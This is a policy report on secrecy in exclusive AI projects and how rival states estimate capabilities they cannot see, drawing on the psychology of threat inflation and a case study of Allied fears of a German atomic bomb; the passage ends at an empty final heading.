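# Secrecy in exclusive AI projects and how rivals estimate what they cannot see

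## What a closed AI project hides, and from whom

An exclusive AI project is one state's or company's effort to build advanced AI for itself, closed to rivals. Outsiders may know that the project exists and roughly what it costs, but not what its best systems can do or how its staff build them. Rivals still have to decide how much to spend, how long to test for safety and whether to negotiate, so they estimate what they cannot see. What will they assume, and would seeing more make them calmer or more hurried?

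Most of the writing on these questions concerns the United States and China, and a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives two opposed answers to the second question. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which no state knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely.

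This report calls Brundage's worry "race pressure", meaning the incentive to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get there first. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, expressed this pressure when he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

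In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. Suppose an American company moves its research behind military-grade security to prevent theft. Chinese planners now see less of the research, and what they do see looks more like a weapons laboratory. If they respond with a closed project of their own, the Americans may end up worse off than before they tightened security, even though nobody meant any harm.

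Worst-case inference means acting as if a rival has the most dangerous capability that the evidence does not rule out. A nearly pure example comes from Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He told Axios (2025) that he had said to his fellow commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and that they should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is partly sensible, since intelligence agencies do miss things, but the rule leaves no room for reassuring evidence because it treats silence from China much the same as bad news. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND volume, also points out that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could provoke a preventive attack even if the breakthrough is technically unrealistic.

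Threat inflation means estimating a rival's capability or intent as higher than the evidence available at the time warrants. It is a different fault from worst-case inference, because a government can prepare for the worst while its analysts report without exaggeration. An estimate that later turns out too high was not inflated if the evidence supported it when the analysts wrote it.

### Four things a project can hide

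A project can conceal that it exists, how capable its systems are, how its staff made them, and what they are for. It can reveal any one of these and still hide another.

A company can hide the existence of a particular model even when the broad purpose of its work is public. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, are known to build general-purpose AI models, but outsiders rely on each company to tell them which models it is training or already using internally. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the US government a partial right to know by requiring companies to report plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

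A closed project can hide how capable a model is even when rivals know the model exists. If a company names its next model but publishes no test results before the launch, rivals have to guess how good it is.

A developer's methods often stay hidden even when its model's capabilities are visible. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and test it. But the weights do not come with an account of how the developer arrived at them. In November 2026 a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claimed that much of the apparent progress of Chinese open-weight models rests on capabilities that their makers extracted from American ones. The report argues for penalties on such extraction, so it is not a neutral source. But if the claim is even partly right,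 an American analyst who treats a Chinese model's scores as a measure of what its laboratory could do unaided will overestimate that laboratory.

Purpose is probably the hardest of the four to show, even for an owner who wants to show it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND volume that civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. A model that finds security flaws in its owner's software can also find them in the software of a foreign power grid. The American government is quite open about the existence and funding of its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. But the executive order that launched it in November 2025, quoted in CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, lists scientific discovery, national security and "energy dominance" in a single sentence. A reader in Beijing cannot tell from that how much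 of the work is military.

Secrecy in an AI race need not be all or nothing. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, hid both its existence and its methods. AI rivals could instead guard their techniques closely while the general level of their systems was common knowledge, and each side could then judge the size of the lead without spying. But a company that evaluates its own model has reasons to exaggerate its abilities to investors and perhaps to understate them to regulators, and a rival state has little reason to believe it in either case.

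### Four audiences

A closed AI project also hides different things from different outsiders, who include the public, the home government, competing firms and rival states.

The public sees the least, generally only what the owner chooses to publish. Rivals can see anything the public can, so an owner who wants to keep a fact from the Chinese government or a competing company usually has to keep it from voters too.

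A home government can get private access to a closed project, although the American government has had to rely largely on the companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency the model itself before release, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

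Such a law would open AI projects to the US government but not to China. It might even make them more alarming to China, since every leading American model would pass through the NSA, an electronic spying agency.

An AI project's competitors can also be its customers. A firm that buys access to a rival's model can study the model's answers and train its own system on them, which is the basic technique behind the extraction criticized in the House report. The rival can prevent this only by withholding the product, however secret it keeps its methods.

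Finally, rival states learn what the other audiences let slip and what they can find out for themselves, but direct requests yield little. A delegation from the US-China commission visited China in July 2026, its first trip there in seven years. Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, complained afterwards that many of the meetings it had sought never took place. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, quotes the analyst Denis Simon on the reason. He said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and that a frank talk between its members and the heads of leading Chinese technology companies would carry risks for China and bring it little in return. Beijing's position is reasonable given its interests, but it leaves the commission, which already assumes the worst, with less information to correct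 its assumptions.

### A national project, proposed and not built

The most closed form of AI development proposed is a single state project. In November 2024, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed one. Its first recommendation, which all twelve members approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposed means were fairly ordinary: multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system the Pentagon uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

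The commission's recommendation calls for money and priority but does not mention secrecy. The commission left others to decide how closed the AGI programme would be. When Kuiken explained the idea to Axios, he cited both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which showed its results on live television, as models of contracting with industry. Still, a foreign government that reads "Manhattan Project" will probably think of secrecy before it thinks of contracting.

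Hastings-Woodhouse describes what a fully centralised version might involve, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By claiming most of the computing power needed for the largest training runs, the government could in effect ban such runs elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. Her design includes a division to track adversaries' progress, so the closed project would itself have to estimate what other closed projects were doing. It also includes emergency channels from the technical teams to the leadership, because secrecy can leave a project's own leaders poorly informed, and the people working directly with a dangerous model would be the first to know about it.

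By late 2026 Washington had set up several AI initiatives that borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project, but none was a closed AI project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and press reports compared the Genesis Mission with the original. The Genesis Mission is an effort to use AI in research, with over $5 billion in federal commitments across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, and Japan is a paying partner. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is led by an intelligence chief, Clayton. It coordinates policy and must write a report within 120 days, but it is not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes. Companies still build the models, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that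 a few chief executives decide whether to release them.

The commission, meanwhile, was emphasizing other matters. In August 2026 Kuiken described a national data strategy as the commission's most important recommendation. The technology chapters of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its effort to control the AI supply chain, from chips to models.

State control of AI now has other advocates, with other motives. Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Around the same time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought nationalisation unlikely on the current path. SoylentNews reported both stories. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he distrusts the owners, and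 his argument does not involve a race against China. Some in Congress want to stop the race altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither had become law by late November. By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so a crash programme on the 2024 model looked further off than it had two years earlier.

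### Closure inside companies

Existing secrecy around AI is mostly corporate, and less clear-cut than that of an isolated government laboratory. After a company trains a model, its own staff start using it, sometimes long before customers hear of it, and sometimes the company never releases it. During that time, the best system in the world may be one that no outsider has tested. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that serious risks can arise at this stage: someone may steal the model, developers may misuse it, or it may speed up AI research beyond what its overseers can follow. The last possibility affects rivals most directly. If a hidden model helps to build its successor, a rival who judges the company by its products sees only what it could do in the past, and may not notice that its progress has sped up. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts transparency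 first among its seven areas for action and asks that both government and the public get more information about automated AI research inside companies.

Restricted release lies between internal use and an ordinary launch. The company announces a model but gives access only to chosen users, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Rivals learn that the model exists and hear the developer's claims about its abilities, but they cannot check those claims, which may be dramatic.

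### Why owners want secrecy

Owners have respectable reasons for all this, and the reasons do not all call for hiding the same things.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. Gibbons describes harm that comes after a model's release, when people use it at scale to attack infrastructure or work on biological weapons. That is a reason to control who can use a model, but a much weaker reason to hide that the model exists or how it scored. A very detailed account of a dangerous skill could still help an attacker.

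Preventing theft requires more secrecy. Whoever copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep determined states out without government help. The fear of theft is therefore also an argument for involving the state, with the security dilemma that follows. This secrecy protects weights, methods and building layouts, but again not necessarily the general level of capability. It can also fail, as it did when Soviet agents got into the Manhattan Project despite its guards.

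Of the reasons for secrecy, the wish to keep a lead gives an owner cause to hide the most. When a laboratory announces a new capability, its competitors learn that it is possible and can start spending to match it. To avoid this, an owner will want to hide what its AI can do, which is what a nervous rival most wants to know. The rival may then overestimate the owner's AI and speed up anyway.

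## How missing information becomes a high estimate

Governments build an estimate of a hidden programme in stages. Analysts gather fragments of evidence, such as a budget line or a satellite photograph, and work out a range of possibilities consistent with it. A planner then picks one number, because equipment orders require a specific figure, and ministers base a policy on it. The estimate can rise at every stage, sometimes without anyone lying or making a mistake.

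### Reading the fragments

Most fragments of information fit more than one explanation, and analysts tend to choose the one they already believed. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Robert Jervis (1968) argues that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cites Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman's experiment with playing cards in the wrong colours, such as red spades. Participants needed a longer look to recognise these than ordinary cards, and sometimes mistook them at first for normal ones.

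Jervis does not think this habit is stupid, because no theory explains every observation, and an analyst who changed his mind with each new report would never hold a view long enough to use it. He points out that in the 1930s Churchill fitted German actions to his own beliefs just as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be right. The habit therefore pulls an estimate towards whatever the analyst expected, whether that was high or low.

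Observers usually expect bad things of a rival. Jervis thinks that statesmen wrongly suspect a plot against their country more often than they miss a real one, although he bases this on his reading of diplomatic history and gives no count. Some officials regard suspicion as their job. People who know that they mean no harm also find it hard to believe that others fear them, so they mistake a frightened reaction for an aggressive one. Observers also overestimate how coordinated a foreign government is, because they see its decisions but not the quarrels behind them. If a Chinese ministry buys chips in the same month that a province approves a power station, an American analyst may mistake two unrelated decisions for one secret programme.

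The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon reach a similar view from laboratory research in *Hawkish Biases* (2009). They define a bias as an error that is more likely in one direction than the other, and claim that almost all the biases psychologists had recently found make a hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. In one experiment they describe, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even readers who knew the writer had been assigned a side treated the essay as a sign of what he really thought. A government that makes the same error will attribute a rival's secrecy to an aggressive character, when the rival may only be afraid of theft.

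Kahneman and Renshon concede that they cannot prove a bias was at fault in any given decision. One of the biases they describe also seems to produce low estimates of a rival, not high ones. People overrate their own abilities, and leaders who overrate their own army in effect underrate the enemy's. According to a 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the two errors concern different things, since states exaggerate both the threats around them and their own power to deal with those threats. That answer is reasonable for judging how hostile a rival is. It is less convincing for a technology race, where the question is who is ahead, and overrating yourself has the same effect as underrating the other side.

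When evidence runs out, analysts often assume that a rival wants what their own country wants and would pursue it the same way, a habit called mirror-imaging. Kyle Balzer's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published in The Strategy Bridge, describes how American analysts of the 1950s assumed the Soviet Union shared their preferences and their country's industrial capacity. In 1955 they forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. The Soviet Union never built that fleet, and the analysts went on to make the same kind of assumption about missiles. Soviet planners, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, worried more about Central Europe, and until the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces.

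Mirror-imaging can also push an estimate down. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought American restraint might persuade the Soviet Union to stop competing, but the Soviet build-up continued. Analysts will tend to guess high when their own country is building fast and low when it is slowing down.

### Finding nothing

Dwayne Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles* that as long as any Soviet territory remained unexamined, US Air Force analysts and generals insisted that it could hold large numbers of missiles, and that America therefore needed large numbers of its own. They were right that missiles may well be where nobody has looked, but every area searched without result should lower the estimate. Suppose an analyst gives a secret site a 20 per cent chance of existing. If she searches half of the places where it could be, with cameras that would certainly have seen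 it, and finds nothing, she should lower the chance to about 11 per cent. Under worst-case inference, she would keep planning as if the site existed until she had searched everywhere.

An analyst can learn even less from official silence. A state that never comments on its laboratories will stay silent whether or not they have made a breakthrough, so its silence should barely change the estimate. Silence is informative when it is new, for instance when scientists who used to publish suddenly stop.

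Thinking harder does not make up for missing evidence, and may make judgements worse. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment by Roderick Kramer in which players of a computer game spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies. They became more suspicious of their partners and more confident in wrong judgements.

### What a rival could do and what it probably will

An estimate of what a rival could build if it tried (a "possible" estimate) is almost always higher than an estimate of what it is likely to build (a "probable" estimate). A reader can easily mistake the first for the second.

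Estimates of what a rival could do come from military staff work, where they make sense. The CIA's *Notes in National Intelligence* quotes a US Joint Chiefs of Staff dictionary that defines an enemy's "capabilities" to include all the courses of action open to him, given the time, the terrain and the strength of his forces. A field commander needs that full list because the enemy may choose any item on it the next morning. But an estimate of weapons production covers years, during which a rival could do many things, most of which would mean giving up something else.

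Suppose a Chinese company owns 100,000 advanced chips. It could use them all to train a single model, but it will probably need most of them to serve its customers, so it will more likely use 30,000 for the training run. Both numbers are sound, but if someone copies the larger one into a briefing and leaves out the word "could", readers may mistake the maximum for the likely figure.

### Choosing a number to plan for

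Even a planner with an unbiased range of estimates has reason to pick a number near the top, because overestimating the rival wastes his country's money, while underestimating it may lose a war. Jervis says that officials in doubtful cases often feel they are "playing it safe" when they treat another state as hostile, and he does not think correcting this tendency would necessarily serve their aims. They have to weigh how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

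In an invented example, a government must decide how many hidden weapons to prepare for. It loses 9 units for each weapon it fails to prepare for and 1 unit for each it prepares for needlessly. Preparing for one more weapon saves 9 if the rival has more than the plan covers, and otherwise wastes 1. This is worthwhile until the chance that the rival has more falls to one in ten, where the expected saving (9 × 0.1) equals the expected waste (1 × 0.9). The government should therefore plan for the 90th percentile of its range, the number it thinks the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. In general, the right percentile is the loss per weapon from underestimating, divided by the sum of the losses per weapon from underestimating and overestimating.

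Suppose the analysts' median estimate is 10, so they think the true number is as likely to be above 10 as below it. Suppose also that their uncertainty is lognormal, so the number is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 4 and 27, and the 90th percentile is 10 × e^1.28, or about 36. If the rival then lets in some visitors, and what they see halves the standard deviation, the 90th percentile falls to 10 × e^0.64, or about 19. The planning figure has nearly halved, even though the analysts' median estimate of the rival is still 10.

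| Situation | Median | Log standard deviation | Cost of underestimating to cost of overestimating | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival | 10 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 36 |
| More open rival | 10 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 19 |
| Closed rival, costlier overestimates | 10 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 20 |
| More open rival, exaggerated belief | 20 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 38 |

A government that plans for 36 while its analysts report a median of 10 is being prudent, but by its own estimate it will prepare for too much nine times out of ten. Historians who later compare its purchases with the rival's real arsenal will find repeated overestimates, even though nobody exaggerated the threat.

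The last row of the table describes a different government, which has better information and so a narrower range. It has convinced itself that the median is 20, though the evidence supports 10, so it plans for 38. An outsider who saw only the two budgets could not tell the prudent government from the biased one. If the rival became more open, the prudent government would lower its plan as soon as its range narrowed, but the biased one might explain away whatever the rival showed it.

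Safety margins can also be added on top of each other. Suppose an analyst whose median estimate is 10 reports 36 to be safe. If the planner mistakes 36 for the median and adds a margin of the same proportion, he arrives at about 130. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) thought this was a mostly false account of the US missile programme after Sputnik, although he said it was the accepted one. In that account, "worst case" planning was added to an initial overestimate.

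The example depends heavily on the ratio of nine to one. At 99 to one, the government should plan for the 99th percentile, and the figure rises above 100. Worst-case inference is the extreme version, in which the median no longer matters and the figure is limited only by what the evidence can exclude. Secrecy greatly inflates a worst-case plan because it leaves less evidence to exclude high figures.

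But the ratio can also fall, because overestimating a rival may do harm beyond the wasted money. Jervis counts an unnecessary cycle of arms and tension among the harms of misreading a rival. An unneeded weapon may lead the other side to build more weapons, and a laboratory that wrongly believes it is behind may cut its safety tests. If such effects lower the ratio to three to one, the right percentile is the 75th and the planning figure is about 20. Counting all the harm from a race would then lower the planning figure almost as much as the rival's greater openness did.

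### Agencies with a stake in the answer

The people who produce an estimate often have a stake in the result. Jervis warns governments against letting an agency's future depend on a particular picture of other states. His example is the CIA, which would have lost its special position if the "back alleys" of world politics had stopped mattering. He says it interpreted information in ways that stressed the need for its methods. The Air Force analysts in Day's account belonged to the service that would get the new American missiles. Politicians can gain from alarm too. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* treats the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead, as an example of how election politics can harm judgements about threats.

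These people may be sincere. Jervis cites a study by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon, who gave business executives the same facts about a company and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. The executives' answers heavily reflected their own departments. Not every interest favours a high figure, since a finance ministry would usually prefer a low one. Jervis's remedy is to set such biases against each other by appointing people to argue for unpopular readings of the evidence, ideally people who believe in them.

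Leaders and intelligence agencies also look at different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) tests three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. The first is that observers go by costly actions, such as a withdrawal from a foreign war. The second is that they go by changes in the adversary's arsenal. The third, her own, is that what they notice depends on who they are. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials to study how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the United States viewed the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

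The evidence best fitted Yarhi-Milo's own explanation. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents in person. Intelligence agencies relied on the weapons inventories they had learned to count. She does not ask which of them judged correctly. But if agencies infer intentions from inventories, an inflated count will probably make a rival look more hostile as well as stronger.

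### A test of nearly 2,000 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of how well officials judge uncertainty. Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending one of four advanced military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The survey produced 63,130 judgements.

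The officials were far too confident. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 or 58 per cent of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Spending two minutes reading about earlier groups' mistakes made new participants more cautious and noticeably more accurate, though Friedman could not test whether the improvement lasted.

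Unlike exaggeration, however, overconfidence would lower the figure the government plans for in the planning example, because an overconfident analyst draws the range too narrow. If the deviation should be 1 and he reports 0.5, the government plans for 19 when it should plan for 36, and ends up less prepared than it means to be.

In a second experiment, Friedman gave half of a group one version of a question and the other half its opposite, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110, and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions. People leaned towards believing whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to threat inflation.

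I expect the effect to be modest, since an excess of ten points across two questions is about five points for each. It also depends on the wording. People would give too high a probability if asked whether China has built such a system, and also if asked whether it has failed to build one. Threat assessments contain many questions of the first kind. Friedman advises dividing the probability among several explanations at once. He notes that American analysts might have done better with Iraq's imported aluminium tubes in 2002 if they had weighed centrifuges, rockets and other uses side by side.

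Friedman's surveys measured quick intuitions, whereas a finished intelligence estimate takes much more work. He reports that earlier research on real estimates gave mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. So officials' first guesses are probably worse than what their agencies eventually write, though a minister in a hurry may act on the first guess anyway.

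### When secrecy makes estimates too low

Secrecy can also lead rivals to underestimate a project. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Wohlstetter disputed the "myth of invariable" overestimation, arguing that American analysts had underestimated later Soviet missile deployments for much longer than they had feared a missile gap. American intelligence also failed to forecast China's entry into the Korean War, despite having collected evidence that pointed to it. A paper for the Atlantic Council attributes this failure partly to mirror-imaging, the same habit that produced the inflated bomber forecast a few years later.

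Whether outsiders overestimate or underestimate a rival's project depends largely on what the rival has hidden. If they know the project exists but not how far it has got, they will probably guess high, especially when they fear its owner and think an underestimate would be disastrous. If they don't suspect the project at all, they have no range from which to pick a cautious number, so their estimate is in effect zero. Jervis argues that misperception is hardest to correct when observers have no concept for what they are looking at. He mentions analysts who read photographs of an enemy's secret weapons site differently once they believed a previously unknown object might be there.

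Hidden methods can also lead analysts to underestimate a rival. If an analyst counts a rival's chips and assumes it needs as many as an American laboratory does, the analyst will miss a way of training a model with fewer chips. Contempt for a rival's scientists would also lead to low estimates.

Underestimating a rival can lead a state to overestimate threats later. Jervis observes that a state that has suffered from one kind of danger becomes quick to see it again, even where it is absent. The United States underestimated Japan before the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and in the 1950s, Balzer notes, American planners were obsessed with a "nuclear Pearl Harbor".

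Finally, a rival may be hiding weakness. A strong state can keep quiet so that nobody hurries to catch up, but a weak state can do the same to stop others taking advantage of it. The weak state may even boast, as Nikita Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles. Observers who take secrecy for a sign of strength will overestimate the weak state most. It could correct them by revealing its capabilities, but they would then learn how little it could do to defend itself.

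## The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a response to a German programme that the Allies could not see. From 1939 British and American physicists feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb, and by 1942 many thought it was ahead. In fact, German scientists were doing modest research on reactors, and their government had decided not to fund anything much bigger.

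### What the physicists knew

The first warning to reach President Roosevelt contained very little about Germany. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, Einstein (1939) told him that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. About Germany, the letter reported only that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

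Neither fact showed that Germany wanted a bomb, since a country interested only in nuclear power would also keep its uranium. Einstein asked only for a go-between for the government and the physicists, a secure supply of ore and some money for university experiments. Roosevelt received the letter in mid-October 1939 and took two more years to approve serious funding.

The British programme started from a more technical document. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out how to build a bomb from uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) credits them with starting the British effort, which later merged with the American one.

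Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, had no information that anyone else had thought of their idea for an atomic bomb. But they found it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one, because all the necessary theory had been published. They suggested looking into the Czech mines, German uranium purchases abroad and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They also warned that the search might fail, because a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention.

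The Frisch–Peierls memorandum's argument for starting at once held even if Germany had no bomb programme. No shelter would protect a city from the bomb, so the best defence was the threat to retaliate with another. Separating enough uranium would take several months even if everything went well, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would have no answer to it when the proof arrived. This was a strong reason to act on weak evidence, but it also meant that almost no reassuring news about Germany could justify stopping.

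Frisch and Peierls mistakenly thought a bomb needed only about a pound of uranium-235. This probably added to the fear, because it made a small, hidden plant seem plausible. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945, enough for one bomb. By then the plants were using close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Germany would have struggled to power such a complex or protect it from bombers, let alone hide it.

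American fears peaked in mid-1942, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog Restricted Data. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans planned to have their own. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work, and his memo asked for more. He reasoned from American progress, assuming that German physicists were just as able and might have started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton get the faster American programme he wanted.

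This was mirror-imaging, and it was partly right. German physicists did know about the same possibilities at the same time, but Compton could not see that their government had judged the work harder and riskier than the American government had.

### What Germany did

The German army took control of uranium research soon after the war began in September 1939. For nearly three years the two sides' reactor experiments ran roughly in parallel. By mid-1942 both Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Enrico Fermi's in Chicago had built experimental reactors that multiplied neutrons, though neither could yet sustain a chain reaction.

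By then the German army had already lost interest. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, scientists received an order to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office decided to hand the uranium project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In a February 1942 report, the office discussed reactors for ships and power stations but said it could not yet judge the prospects of an explosive. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded that trying to develop a bomb was futile, and only afterwards started the V-2 rocket programme.

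After that, the American program was far larger than the German one. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for all German wartime nuclear work, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. Germany produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, while a single medium-sized American reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes.

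Historians still argue about how to describe the German effort. Mark Walker, who wrote the first thorough studies of it, says the scientists tried as hard as they could with the materials they had, although the state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. They point out that no German physicist produced anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, and that the army's technical report showed no work on how a bomb would explode. In their view, Germany never started building a bomb, so it cannot be said to have failed.

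They also conclude that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940. Making plutonium, a metal that forms inside reactors, was cheaper than separating uranium. If they are right, Germany had missed its chance two years before Compton wrote his memo, although neither side could have known that.

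### Evidence the Allies had and did not trust

Any good physics library held some reassuring evidence. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read these journals in the early years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Soviet scientists reached the same view from a book Heisenberg published on cosmic rays. The Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically.

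But a state at war can also publish to mislead. In about late 1941, Klaus Fuchs, another physicist in the British project, examined a German paper on isotope separation. He found little of practical value in it but warned that it might be a "blind". Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, raised the same possibility in March 1944 about a German paper that seemed to show great ignorance. This suspicion was reasonable for any single paper, but it is harder to believe that Germany faked hundreds while its best physicists secretly worked full-time on something else.

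*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), on the popular history site Military History Now, claims that British intelligence knew by the summer of 1942 that heavy water from occupied Norway, which German reactor experiments needed, was going to just two addresses, at least one of them purely academic. It says the British did not tell the Americans, who might otherwise have avoided building the bomb. The shipments do suggest small-scale research, but Chicago's project had also begun that way, and the shipments could not have ruled out a German expansion the following year.

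The American effort to find out more about German atomic work began late. Alarmed scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, to set up the country's first scientific intelligence programme in the summer of 1942. According to a book review in War on the Rocks, it faltered until the Manhattan Project absorbed it in September 1943. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, was then responsible both for building the American bomb and for finding out whether Germany was building one.

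By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress toward a bomb. They had an informant in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. They could also account for Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were leading a secret bomb project, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require.

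In January 1944 Groves replied that a German atomic weapon was indeed unlikely, but that while "definite possibilities" remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He said that reports that Germany had enough uranium, and the early interest of its scientists, would first have to be "explained away". This is close to pure worst-case inference, since Groves agreed that a German weapon was improbable but still planned for the possibility.

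### What Alsos found

The Alsos mission finally settled the question of how close Germany was to a bomb. Its soldiers and scientists followed the advancing Allied armies through Europe. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they captured most of the key German scientists, stocks of uranium ore and thousands of research documents. They also tested river water for traces of radioactivity.

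The breakthrough came at Strasbourg in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Alsos mission, learned nothing from interrogating the scientists he found there, but he saw from their papers that Germany was far from having a bomb, according to Big Think. He soon reported that it had none and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the remaining people and material in the spring of 1945.

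The Allies therefore learned the truth gradually. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling some of the same men that there *had been* a serious race early on. The growth of the American project may have done as much as spying to change his mind. Wellerstein agrees with a reader of his blog that once officials saw how large an undertaking the bomb was, they found it hard to imagine Germany building one unnoticed.

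### Why the work continued

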